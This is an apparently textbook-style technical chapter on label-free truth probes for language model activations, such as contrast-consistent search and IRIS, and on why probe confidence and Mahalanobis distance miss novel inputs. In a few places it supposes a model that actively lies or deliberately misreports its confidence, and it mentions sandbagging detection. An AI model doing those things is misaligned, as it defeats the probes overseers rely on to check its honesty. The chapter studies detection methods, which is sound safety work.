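The truth probes described so far learned from labelled examples, and many failed because the labels also correlated with something other than truth. Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search (CCS) was the first attempt to find truth in activations without labels.

Finding truth without labels is useful because people can't always supply correct labels. A model trained to produce answers that people rate highly may learn to write falsehoods that the raters can't detect. The raters' labels are then wrong in the cases where a truth probe would be most useful, and a probe trained on them would learn the same mistakes.

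### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. The researcher writes out each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records an activation for each version. The researcher then normalises the activations by subtracting the average "yes" activation from every "yes" version and the average "no" activation from every "no" version. This is meant to remove differences caused by the answer words themselves, since a probe could otherwise separate the two versions perfectly by detecting the word "Yes".

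A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Training minimises the average over all questions of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises it unless at least one probability is close to 0.

| Pair | p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
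|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and confident | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Consistent but undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inconsistent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The final score is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For the first pair this is 0.9, so the answer is "yes".

But a probe that output 0.1 and 0.9 for that pair would give the answer "no" with the same loss, so the loss can't determine which end of the score means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and reported the higher accuracy, which can't be below 50%. They also describe a way to find the direction without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, joining them with "and" should produce a false statement, and the side where the probe puts the combined statement is the false one. Some later work still uses labels for this step, including the version of CCS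 in the benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026).

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is encouraging, but most of the other models were hardly affected. A prefix of correct answers also had similar effects, so the absurd prefix may have confused UnifiedQA because it was unusual. Burns and colleagues did not test models that actively lie.

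### Does it need data from the test topic?

Azaria and Mitchell objected that CCS requires rephrasing each statement as a question, running the model on two versions of it, and training on data from the same topic as the test. They considered it unsuitable for checking what a model writes in practice.

The objection about training data is only partly right. Burns and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. However, they normalised each test dataset using its own averages, which requires a batch of unlabelled questions from the new source. The first input from an unknown source can't be normalised this way, because the average would be its own activation, and subtracting that leaves only zeros.

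Normalisation also works best when the right answers are mixed. If "yes" is correct for every question in a batch, all the "yes" versions are true, so subtracting their average removes the signal for truth along with the signal for the word "yes". Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), using solutions to school mathematics problems. CCS did much worse when all the training solutions were correct than it did with a balanced set. The same reasoning does not explain why CCS did as well as with the balanced set, or better, when all the solutions were incorrect.

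### Consistency does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that features unrelated to truth can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly.

A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. Suppose h is 1 for questions that do and 0 for the rest, and the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two outputs always add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero too. The probe's final score is h, so it sorts questions by whether they mention an animal.

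Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem starts from any trained probe. Replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their value on some questions, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, leaves the first term at 0.01. The original second term would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the minimum of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.1 in both cases. Flipping the probabilities on the right questions can then turn any probe into any other classifier without changing the corrected loss.

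The theorems prove that a low loss is not evidence that a probe has found truth, but they don't prove that CCS will find something else. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the probes they construct may be impossible to express as a linear function of the activations, or training may never reach them. To track whether a question is about animals, a linear probe would need a direction that separates "yes" from "no" one way for questions about animals and the opposite way for all others. A language model seems unlikely to represent many such combinations.

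Their experiments suggest that a model represents more such features than one might expect. They took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompt. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%. Many training runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead learned to identify the added word perfectly. The effect was weaker on a topic-classification dataset, where some runs still found the right answer.

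A more realistic version inserted a character's opinion, as in "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. This is consistent with the result for the absurd prefix, because that prefix was the same for every question and normalisation could remove much of its effect, whereas Alice's opinion varied between questions. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, showed the effect clearly only when the prompt repeated her view several times.

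Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency conditions won't solve the problem. Representing what many different people believe helps a model predict human writing, and each person's beliefs may be as consistent as the truth. Their argument is speculative, but it is hard to think of a logical condition that would rule out a well-informed character with one false belief.

Consistency is better suited to exposing errors than to identifying truths. If a model accepts both a claim and its negation, it must be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measures how often two models make this error on the same pair of claims. This doesn't require labels for which claim is true, but it misses every case where a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

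### Why CCS often works anyway

CCS can find truth without labels partly because, in simple datasets, truth is the main thing that differs within each pair. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and takes the direction along which these differences vary most. This method ignores the consistency condition, but its accuracy was 70.1%, only about 1 point below that of CCS.

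Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the CCS loss in turn. On statements about cities, accuracy was 99% with both terms, 98% with only the confidence term, and 70% with only the consistency term. A probe needs a direction along which activations vary widely to give confident answers, so the confidence term favours whatever feature is most prominent.

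Another method replaces the loss with a direct search for the direction v that minimises the average of (x⁺·v)(x⁻·v), where x⁺ and x⁻ are the normalised activations for the two versions in each pair. The product is strongly negative when, along v, the two versions lie far from zero on opposite sides. The search has an exact solution, so it doesn't depend on random starting weights, and it also ranks the other directions that separate the pairs.

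This ranking explained a failure on COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, where CCS's accuracy was close to chance. The top direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, and the second was 70% accurate on the questions. Several strong directions are therefore a sign that the pairs differ in more than truth. Detecting this takes no labels, but choosing the second direction over the first does.

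### Learning from the model's own checks

Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) take a different approach, called IRIS, in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*. They ask a language model to reason step by step about whether a statement is true, and record the activation at the last token of its response. In a separate prompt, they ask the model for the probability that the statement is correct. They then train a small network with the same design as SAPLMA to predict this stated probability from the activation.

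Since the stated probabilities are often wrong, training blends each one with the network's current prediction:

target = β × stated probability + (1 − β) × prediction

With β = 0.8, for example, a stated probability of 0.9 and a prediction of 0.4 give a target of 0.8. This can smooth out scattered errors, but probably not errors the model makes consistently.

The tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three datasets: an extended version of Azaria and Mitchell's true-false statements, ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions (HaluEval2), and Wikipedia articles continued by six models (HELM). The table gives average accuracy.

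| Method | True-false statements | HaluEval2 | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 63.2% | 56.9% | 56.8% |
| Asking the model directly | 85.4% | 63.7% | 60.2% |
| IRIS | 90.4% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| SAPLMA, with true labels | 89.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| IRIS activations, with true labels | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% |

IRIS beat the next-best unsupervised method by 2.8, 4.6 and 6.3 percentage points on the three collections. CCS did worse than asking the model directly on 16 of the 18 subsets and was barely ahead on the other two. CCS's advantage in 2022 may have been partly due to the use of models that were poor at answering questions.

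SAPLMA's accuracy was about 16 points lower on the other two collections than on the first. Srey and colleagues trained and tested it within each subset, so the drop reflects material that was harder for it and doesn't measure transfer. GPT-4o's accuracy, measured by asking it directly without a probe, fell by 15 and 21 points.

The last row shows that IRIS scores about 1 point lower on the easy statements when it uses stated probabilities instead of true labels. It scores 6 and 9 points lower on the harder collections, where the model knows least and the substitute labels are worst.

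When IRIS was trained on each of six subsets in turn and tested on the other five, its accuracy fell by 3.1 points on average and by 10.5 in the worst case. The drop may be small partly because the probe always reads the end of a response to the same checking instruction, so its inputs differ less between subsets. But accuracy on some subsets was only around 60% even without a change of subset, so it had little room to fall. SAPLMA was not given the same test, so we can't say which transfers better.

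IRIS also depends on the model's outputs for its training labels, whereas Burns and colleagues intended CCS to work even when those outputs were false. When Srey and colleagues asked for the probabilities with misleading prompts, the values all dropped to zero and were useless for training. A model that deliberately misreported its confidence would be a worse problem, because the labels would still look reasonable.

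### Harder tests in 2026

Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and several other methods on data with prominent features besides truth. When a character in the prompt endorsed a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually reduced accuracy by less than 5 points. On political statements from a fact-checking site, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about factual correctness.

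A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers also failed on the political statements. Yet the same probe did best at detecting malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the available training examples were safe. Its AUROC was 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, while no other method exceeded 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67. Labels from an easy, unrelated task can evidently be better than no labels, but not reliably.

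A long conversation can also make a CCS probe inaccurate. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) trained 100 such probes on Gemma 3 and kept the 70 that were at least 90% accurate on new factual questions asked without a preceding conversation. After long conversations, many of these did worse than guessing on equally ordinary questions.

Other successors look for better training signals. *PARALLAX* (2026) trains one probe to tell a response from an altered copy, and another to predict how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) uses labels from text matching and a second language model. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) compares ordinary questions with negated ones to find directions associated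 with negation, then removes these from its readout of the model's judgment.

### What replaces the labels

Each method still has to learn from something, and whatever it learns from can differ from truth.

| Source of the training signal | What the probe may learn instead of truth |
|---|---|
| Human labels (SAPLMA) | anything that accompanies truth in the labelled examples |
| Contradictory pairs (CCS) | any prominent feature that separates the pairs |
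| The model's stated confidence (IRIS) | the model's own mistakes, or what it chooses to report |
| Altered responses (PARALLAX) | traces of the alteration |
| Disagreement between sampled answers (PARALLAX) | uncertainty, which misses confident mistakes |
| Text matching and a second model | the second model's mistakes |

The first row is not clearly the worst. Labels have usually given higher accuracy on questions whose answers people can check. On other questions, it is hard to tell whether a substitute for labels has worked. Canavan and colleagues warn that a substitute's failure could go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

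Probes trained with or without labels still score truth, not novelty. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, which have no factual answer and so should get scores near the middle. The scores for opinions were spread almost as widely as those for mathematics, even for methods that ranked the solutions well. CCS in particular rewards a confident answer on every training pair, and nothing in its loss teaches the probe to respond differently to an unfamiliar input.

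## Why a true-or-false score does not show that an input is new

A truth probe often doesn't give unfamiliar inputs scores near 0.5, even when it makes the best possible use of its training data, so low confidence is not a reliable warning that an input is new. A small example shows why.

### Three inputs to one probe

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x₁ and x₂. True statements centre on (2, 0) and false ones on (−2, 0). In both groups, each number has a standard deviation of 1 and varies independently of the other. If true and false statements are equally common, the log-odds of "true" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "false") are

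½(x₁ + 2)² − ½(x₁ − 2)² = 4x₁

The terms in x₂ are the same for both groups, so they cancel. The best possible probe therefore has weights θ = (4, 0) and a bias of zero, and it outputs σ(4x₁).

| Activation | Log-odds | Probe's output | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 8 | 0.9997 | centre of the true statements |
| (2, 10) | 8 | 0.9997 | far from all training data |
| (20, 0) | 80 | 1 to 34 decimal places | far from all training data |
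| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | between the two groups |

The probe's confidence is as high for (2, 10) as for the most typical true statement, and even higher for (20, 0), although both inputs lie at least ten standard deviations from the nearer centre. The only input with low confidence is (0, 0), which is ambiguous but not new, since about 14% of the training statements lie at least as far from their own centre.

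The output of any linear probe depends on an activation x only through θ·x, where θ is the probe's weights. If a displacement u is at right angles to θ, then θ·(x + u) = θ·x, so the output doesn't change however long u is. Moving x along θ, away from the boundary, brings the output ever closer to 0 or 1. An activation of 4,096 numbers has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to θ, and a displacement in a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along θ, so most ways an input can be unusual hardly affect the score.

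The probe is working correctly here. Its output is the probability that a statement is true, given that the statement came from the training source, and the calculation does not test whether it did.

A probe with several layers, such as SAPLMA, can respond to more than one direction, but its score still doesn't show that an input is new. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that networks with ReLU units almost always become highly confident far from their training data. Such a network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function plus a constant within each. As we scale up an activation, it eventually stays in one region, where the log-odds usually grow at a constant rate.

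*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence can't grow without limit when the inputs are bounded, as images are. Activations are bounded too, since a language model has a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum input length. But as (2, 10) shows, an input doesn't have to be infinitely far away to get a confident answer. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable extra class stops a network from becoming arbitrarily confident in its original classes, and that in ReLU networks the extra class dominates once inputs are far enough away. This is only a partial fix, because an operator would still need to know how far is far enough.

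### The argument of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues argue that the problem affects every method that detects new inputs using a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Their argument has five premises:

1. OOD detection asks whether an input came from a different distribution than the training data.
2. A classifier's confidence measures something else, namely how sure it is about which of its own labels to assign.
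3. The two can differ in both directions, because a familiar input may fit two labels and a new input may fit one label very well.
4. Training rewards a classifier only for features that separate its own classes, so it may never learn the features that would set a new input apart.
5. Even if the classifier has learned such features, which ones matter depends on the new data, which the designer hasn't seen.

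They conclude that better scoring rules can't remove the errors, because the rules work with the wrong information.

Their evidence that uncertainty about an input's label differs from uncertainty about whether the input is new comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is defensible. Classifiers were unsure about these photographs, and confidence barely separated them from photographs of classes outside ImageNet, with an AUROC of around 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, got confidence scores much like those of familiar photographs. Across 14 models and three OOD collections, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of new ones on average.

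Li and colleagues illustrated the problem of omitted features with a small image network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the familiar data relative to that data's spread, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

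They also measured how much of the error comes from missing features and how much from not knowing which features to use. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features from both familiar and new images, and treated its remaining error as the minimum for any detector using those features. They also recomputed Mahalanobis distance on a limited number of principal components, choosing the number that best detected the new images. Suppose the ordinary distance has an AUROC of 0.70, the version with chosen components 0.82 and the oracle 0.85. The total error of 0.30 then divides into 0.15 from indistinguishable features, 0.12 from irrelevant features and 0.03 from other causes.

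Across four ImageNet models, choosing the components raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformer models, this closed nearly the whole gap between the ordinary distance and the oracle. But with one of those models, components chosen to detect unfamiliar ImageNet-style photographs made the distance worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals in the iNaturalist collection.

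Calling the oracle's error irreducible is a slight overstatement, because the oracle is linear. If new inputs formed a ring of radius 10 around the familiar data in the two-number example, no straight line could separate the two groups, but distance from the centre would separate them almost perfectly. The oracle's error is therefore a limit only for linear detectors. The dog results are better evidence that information is missing, since distance also failed there.

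### How far the argument applies to truth probes

These experiments used image models, mostly ones trained to tell a fixed set of classes apart. A truth probe uses activations that a language model learned by predicting text of every kind, so they may contain information that distinguishes a city sentence from a software log. Dubanowska and colleagues found evidence of such information when they trained a linear probe to recognise data-to-text prompts and it did so perfectly.

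The image model most like a language model in this respect is DINOv2, which learned from a huge set of unlabeled pictures. In the study by Li and colleagues, indistinguishable features caused more than 5% error on unfamiliar ImageNet-style photographs, even in the largest version of DINOv2. This error fell slowly as the model grew. Much of the gap between the best existing detector and the oracle also remained, because nobody can tell from familiar data alone which features to use.

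So the premise about omitted features is weaker for truth probes, but the premise about confidence applies fully. However rich the activation is, the probe reduces it to one number, which is all that a user of the score sees. In the example, x₂ would immediately show that (2, 10) is new, but θ gives it a weight of zero. The results of Yoo and Skapars on deception have the same pattern. Roleplaying activations had components that could detect sandbagging, but the ordinary probe relied on other components.

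Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested something close to this in 16 language models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They then added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and labelled these "neither" because no model can have learned whether they are true.

They first trained three kinds of probe, including the difference of means and TTPD, on true and false statements only. To let these probes abstain, they used conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to turn each score into a set of plausible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the set didn't contain exactly one label, they counted the answer as "neither". The probes still often confidently labelled statements about invented things "true" or "false". Conformal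 prediction doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee holds only when new inputs come from the same source as the labelled examples. And if a statement about an invented city gets the same score as a typical true statement, no rule based on the score can separate them.

Probes trained on all three classes did much better with the same language models, so the activations contained a usable third signal. The best of these probes combines three linear probes, one for each class, and uses every token. A statement can therefore score low on both "true" and "false", which a single axis doesn't allow. The combined probe also transferred best to the other two subjects.

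But these probes were trained on labelled examples of "neither", so their success doesn't show that anyone could have found the signal without those labels. An invented name is also a narrow kind of novelty, because the sentence around it is familiar and its unusual spelling may be enough for a probe to detect it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves call for tests with more natural examples of things a model doesn't know.

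### Low confidence as an alarm

The simplest fix is to flag every input whose confidence, the larger of p and 1 − p, falls below a threshold. In the two-number example, a threshold of about 0.59 flags 1% of familiar statements, and it flags only inputs with x₁ between −0.09 and 0.09.

How well low confidence identifies new inputs depends on where those inputs lie. If they centre on (2, 10) with the same spread as the familiar statements, their confidence scores have the same distribution too, so the AUROC for detecting them is 0.5. If they centre on (20, 0), the AUROC is almost 0, because the new inputs get higher confidence scores than the familiar ones. Also flagging unusually high confidence would catch these inputs, but it would still miss those around (2, 10).

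Real results vary just as widely. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, fine-tuned image networks on five datasets and, for each, tried to detect images from six others. Detection by low confidence had an average AUROC of 0.98 for a network that tells cats from dogs, but only 0.66 for one that identifies 196 models of car. So even a two-class score can be an excellent detector. However, fine-tuning had adapted the whole network to its task, including how it treats unusual images, while training a probe doesn't change the language model.

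The one language test by Li and colleagues was much less favourable. They used a version of the language model BART fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, four confidence measures also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs based on image captions, no better than guessing, and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia.

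The caption result is a failure of OOD detection, but it might not be a problem for the user. The captions come with the same kind of question that BART was trained to answer, so its confidence may have been justified. The sentence pairs from Wikipedia are more worrying because their task also differs from the one BART was trained on.

Confidence can be unreliable even as a measure of whether the answer is right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to estimate how likely a model is to answer questions correctly. The estimates were reasonably reliable on new datasets in the same domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently reliable when the domain changed, for example from factual questions to mathematics.

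### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of classifiers trained for the same task with different random choices or samples of data. If two probes output 0.99 and 0.01, their average is 0.5, as it is for two probes that both output 0.5, but only the first pair disagrees. We can therefore divide an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

uncertainty of the average = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement between the members

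Ambiguous inputs such as (0, 0) should mainly increase the members' own uncertainty. The hope is that new inputs will increase their disagreement.

Disagreement between probes can reveal a new input when training data are scarce. A probe trained on 100 statements from the two-number example would typically give x₂ a weight of about 0.8, positive or negative, by chance. At (2, 10), that changes the log-odds by 8, so some probes would be nearly certain and others would give a probability near one half. With 10,000 statements, the typical weight is about 0.08, and nearly all the probes would agree on a probability above 0.99 for (2, 10), even though the input is just as new.

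Li and colleagues make this objection more generally. With unlimited familiar data, all the ensemble members would agree on every input, which would imply that no input is OOD. In their experiment with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, estimating uncertainty over the weights became less useful for detecting OOD inputs as the training set grew.

The objection is weaker for truth probes, which often have few training examples relative to their thousands of weights. But each training step changes θ by a multiple of a training activation, so training never changes a probe's weight along a direction in which the training activations have no component. If every probe starts from zero, every probe will still have zero weight along that direction, and the ensemble will agree about an input that is unusual only in that direction. Random starting weights preserve some disagreement there,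 unless a penalty on large weights removes it.

The evidence from image datasets that ensembles can detect new inputs is weak. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) compared many methods on such datasets. An ensemble of five networks did worse on average than a simple method that compares an image's raw pixels with those of its nearest training example.

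### Training on known outliers

The remaining fix is to collect examples of unfamiliar inputs and train on them. One version, called outlier exposure, keeps the original labels but penalizes the classifier unless it gives every label equal probability on these examples. For a truth probe, that is an output of 0.5.

A linear probe can't do this in the two-number example without giving up its original task. Suppose the outliers are true and false statements in an unfamiliar format, centred on (2, 10) and (−2, 10). An output of 0.5 at both centres requires

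2w₁ + 10w₂ + b = 0 and −2w₁ + 10w₂ + b = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w₁ = 0, but w₁ is the only weight that separates true statements from false ones. Intermediate penalties would trade some of one ability for some of the other.

Networks with more layers are less constrained, but Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off between detection and transfer. Outlier exposure helped an image classifier detect most kinds of unfamiliar object. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered or differently sourced images.

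Another version adds a class for "new", as the three-class probes did. Trained on the outliers above, a classifier that separates new from familiar statements would learn log-odds of 10x₂ − 50 that a statement is new. It would be nearly perfect on those outliers, but it would classify (20, 0) as familiar and give (2, −10) a higher probability of being familiar than any training statement. It only had to learn a boundary between x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 10, and the training data gave no information about other directions.

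A detector's success on chosen outliers overstates its success on unknown ones. The usual evaluation trains and tests with the same two datasets, so the detector can score highly by using any difference between them. Shafaei and colleagues added a third dataset. In each round, they trained a detector to separate familiar images from one set of outliers, then tested whether it could separate them from a different set. They repeated this for 308 combinations. A neural network trained directly on the outliers was almost perfect in the two-dataset test, but its average accuracy fell to 68% in the three-dataset test, where guessing gives 50%. The best method they tried, which set a threshold on an adjusted confidence score, stayed below 80%.

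How well a classifier rejects new inputs depends on how closely they resemble the outliers used in training. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "new". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Diers and Pigorsch report a more successful case. They trained a detector to separate familiar images from photographs of food, then tested it on images of other things. Its average AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.85 for using low confidence to flag new images. The detector's AUROC reached 0.99 for the network that identifies cars. But in the hardest case, where the familiar and new images came from two closely related collections, it was only 0.70, compared with 0.84 for low confidence.

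The two studies conflict less than their averages suggest, because the 68% is accuracy at a fixed threshold and the 0.92 is an AUROC. The detectors also differed. Shafaei and colleagues trained a whole network on pixels, and they observe that accuracy was most overstated for the most flexible methods. The food-trained detector received only the classifier's class probabilities, so it had much less opportunity to learn what food looks like. A similar detector for a truth probe would receive only p, so it would again treat (2, 10) exactly like (2, 0).

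### What learnability theory rules out and allows

These failures might only mean that nobody has found the right algorithm. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines this possibility mathematically. It considers a family of situations, each with a familiar distribution and a new one. Detection is learnable for the family if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule in every situation as the amount of data grows.

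Detection isn't learnable if the family includes every possible situation, because the distributions of familiar and new inputs can overlap. Suppose 10% of familiar inputs and 10% of new ones fall in a region where they look the same. If a share α of all inputs is new, accepting everything in that region misclassifies 0.1α of all inputs, while flagging it misclassifies 0.1(1 − α). Accepting produces fewer errors only when α is below one half, and the algorithm can't estimate α because the training data contain no new inputs.

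Fang and colleagues proved that even when the distributions don't overlap, detection can remain unlearnable, under mild conditions, if the algorithm chooses from a set of rules with limited flexibility. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues extended the impossibility results to AUROC, so having to choose a threshold isn't their only cause. They conclude that we shouldn't expect any algorithm to work universally.

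For ordinary neural networks and distributions that don't overlap, detection is learnable under their theory only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text technically meets this condition, but a guarantee of this kind may require seeing a large share of the possible inputs, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ inputs that are ten tokens long.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtained more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. They let the number of examples needed depend on the familiar distribution, instead of requiring one number that works for every familiar distribution.

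| Assumption | Number of examples may vary | Number of examples fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The distributions don't overlap | not learnable | not learnable |
| They are more than a known distance τ apart | learnable | learnable if the familiar data have a known maximum width |
| They don't overlap, and one has a density that varies smoothly to a known degree | learnable | learnable if the familiar data have a known maximum width |
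| They don't overlap, and the familiar data have a density and fill a convex region | learnable | not learnable in two or more dimensions |

Garov and Chaudhuri show that every algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) on some pair of distributions that don't overlap, where α is the share of inputs that are new. If 10% of inputs are new, this lower bound is 9%, while accepting every input would give an error of 10%.

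If we assume a known gap, we can accept an input when it lies within τ of any training example and flag it otherwise. With τ = 5 and plenty of training statements, this rule accepts (0, 0) and flags both (2, 10) and (20, 0). It uses no truth labels. But we have to choose τ before seeing any new data, and the familiar data cannot confirm that the next distribution will lie more than τ away.

The rule also becomes less sensitive as the number of dimensions grows. If an activation had 4,096 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, two familiar activations would typically be about 90 apart, so τ would have to be about 90. Shifting one of the numbers by 10 would increase the distance by only about 0.5, which is less than the distance ordinarily varies. Real activations vary mainly in far fewer directions, so the problem is probably milder in practice, but irrelevant features caused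 the same difficulty in the image experiments.

Even a perfect description of the familiar data doesn't determine the best detector. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single number that averages 0 in familiar data and 2 in new data, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Under a correct model of the familiar data, values far from 0 on either side are unusual, and ranking inputs by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking them from low to high gives 0.92, because the new values tend to be higher, but choosing that ranking requires knowing on which side of the familiar data the new data will fall.

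## How detectors fitted only to familiar data score new inputs

A novelty detector learns only from familiar data, without truth labels. Its most common score is the Mahalanobis distance.

### Mahalanobis distance step by step

1. Run the language model on a set of familiar texts and record one activation x for each.
2. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these activations.
3. For each new input, compute d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).
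4. Choose a threshold, such as the value that 1% of familiar texts exceed, and flag every input above it.

If the numbers in an activation vary independently, d² is the sum of their squared deviations from the mean, each divided by that number's variance.

The texts used to set the threshold should differ from those used to compute μ and Σ. Suppose μ and Σ are computed from 8,192 texts, and each text's activation has 4,096 numbers. If the activations are normally distributed, other familiar texts will have squared distances about twice as large on average as those of the original texts, and a threshold based on the original texts would flag nearly all of them.

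In the earlier two-number example, true statements centre on (2, 0) and false ones on (−2, 0), and their combined mean is (0, 0). The variance of x₁ is 5, with 1 from the spread within each group and 4 from the gap between them, and the variance of x₂ is 1. So d² = x₁²/5 + x₂², and a threshold of about 8 flags 1% of familiar statements.

| Activation | Truth probe's output | Squared distance | Flagged? |
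|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 10) | 0.9997 | 100.8 | yes |
| (20, 0) | almost exactly 1 | 80 | yes |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | no |

The detector flags both of the distant inputs that the probe was sure about, and it accepts (0, 0).

The vector x can also be made of probe outputs instead of activations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fitted the distance to a vector with one probe output per layer. This makes the covariance much easier to estimate, but it discards anything unusual that doesn't change the probes' outputs.

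### New inputs that lie near the mean

The method assumes that new inputs lie farther from the mean than familiar ones do, which can fail even when the new inputs have a different centre. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, splits a group's average squared distance into two parts:

average d² = (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹C)

Here ν is the group's centre, C is its covariance, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term measures how far the centre is from the familiar mean, and the second measures how widely the group spreads around its own centre.

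For the familiar statements in the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 2, so their average score is 2. If a new kind of input centres on (0, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each number, its terms are 1 and 0.3, which add up to an average score of 1.3. The new inputs therefore look more typical than the familiar ones, and almost none would exceed the threshold of 8.

The effect can be much larger in real activations. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, familiar data have an average d² of 4,096. If a new group has 10% less variance in every direction, its spread contributes about 3,686 to its average d². Its centre could then be 20 standard deviations from the familiar mean, and its average d² would still be smaller than that of the familiar data. A batch of text written from one narrow template might well behave like this when the reference set is varied. In several collections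 of real text, Saghir found that new inputs had farther centres and tighter spreads, and that the distance ranked them as more familiar than the reference data.

### Familiar data with several clusters

A single mean also describes data poorly when they form separate clusters. If the true statements were centred on (4, 0) and the false ones on (−4, 0), hardly any familiar statement would lie near (0, 0), yet that point would still have a distance of zero from the mean.

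One remedy is to compute a centre for each group and score each input by its distance to the nearest one. *ReMaD* (2026) states that this version assumes each cluster is normally distributed and all clusters share one covariance matrix. With centres at (4, 0) and (−4, 0), the squared distance of (0, 0) is 16, which is high enough to flag. With the original centres it is only 4, and the detector still accepts the point.

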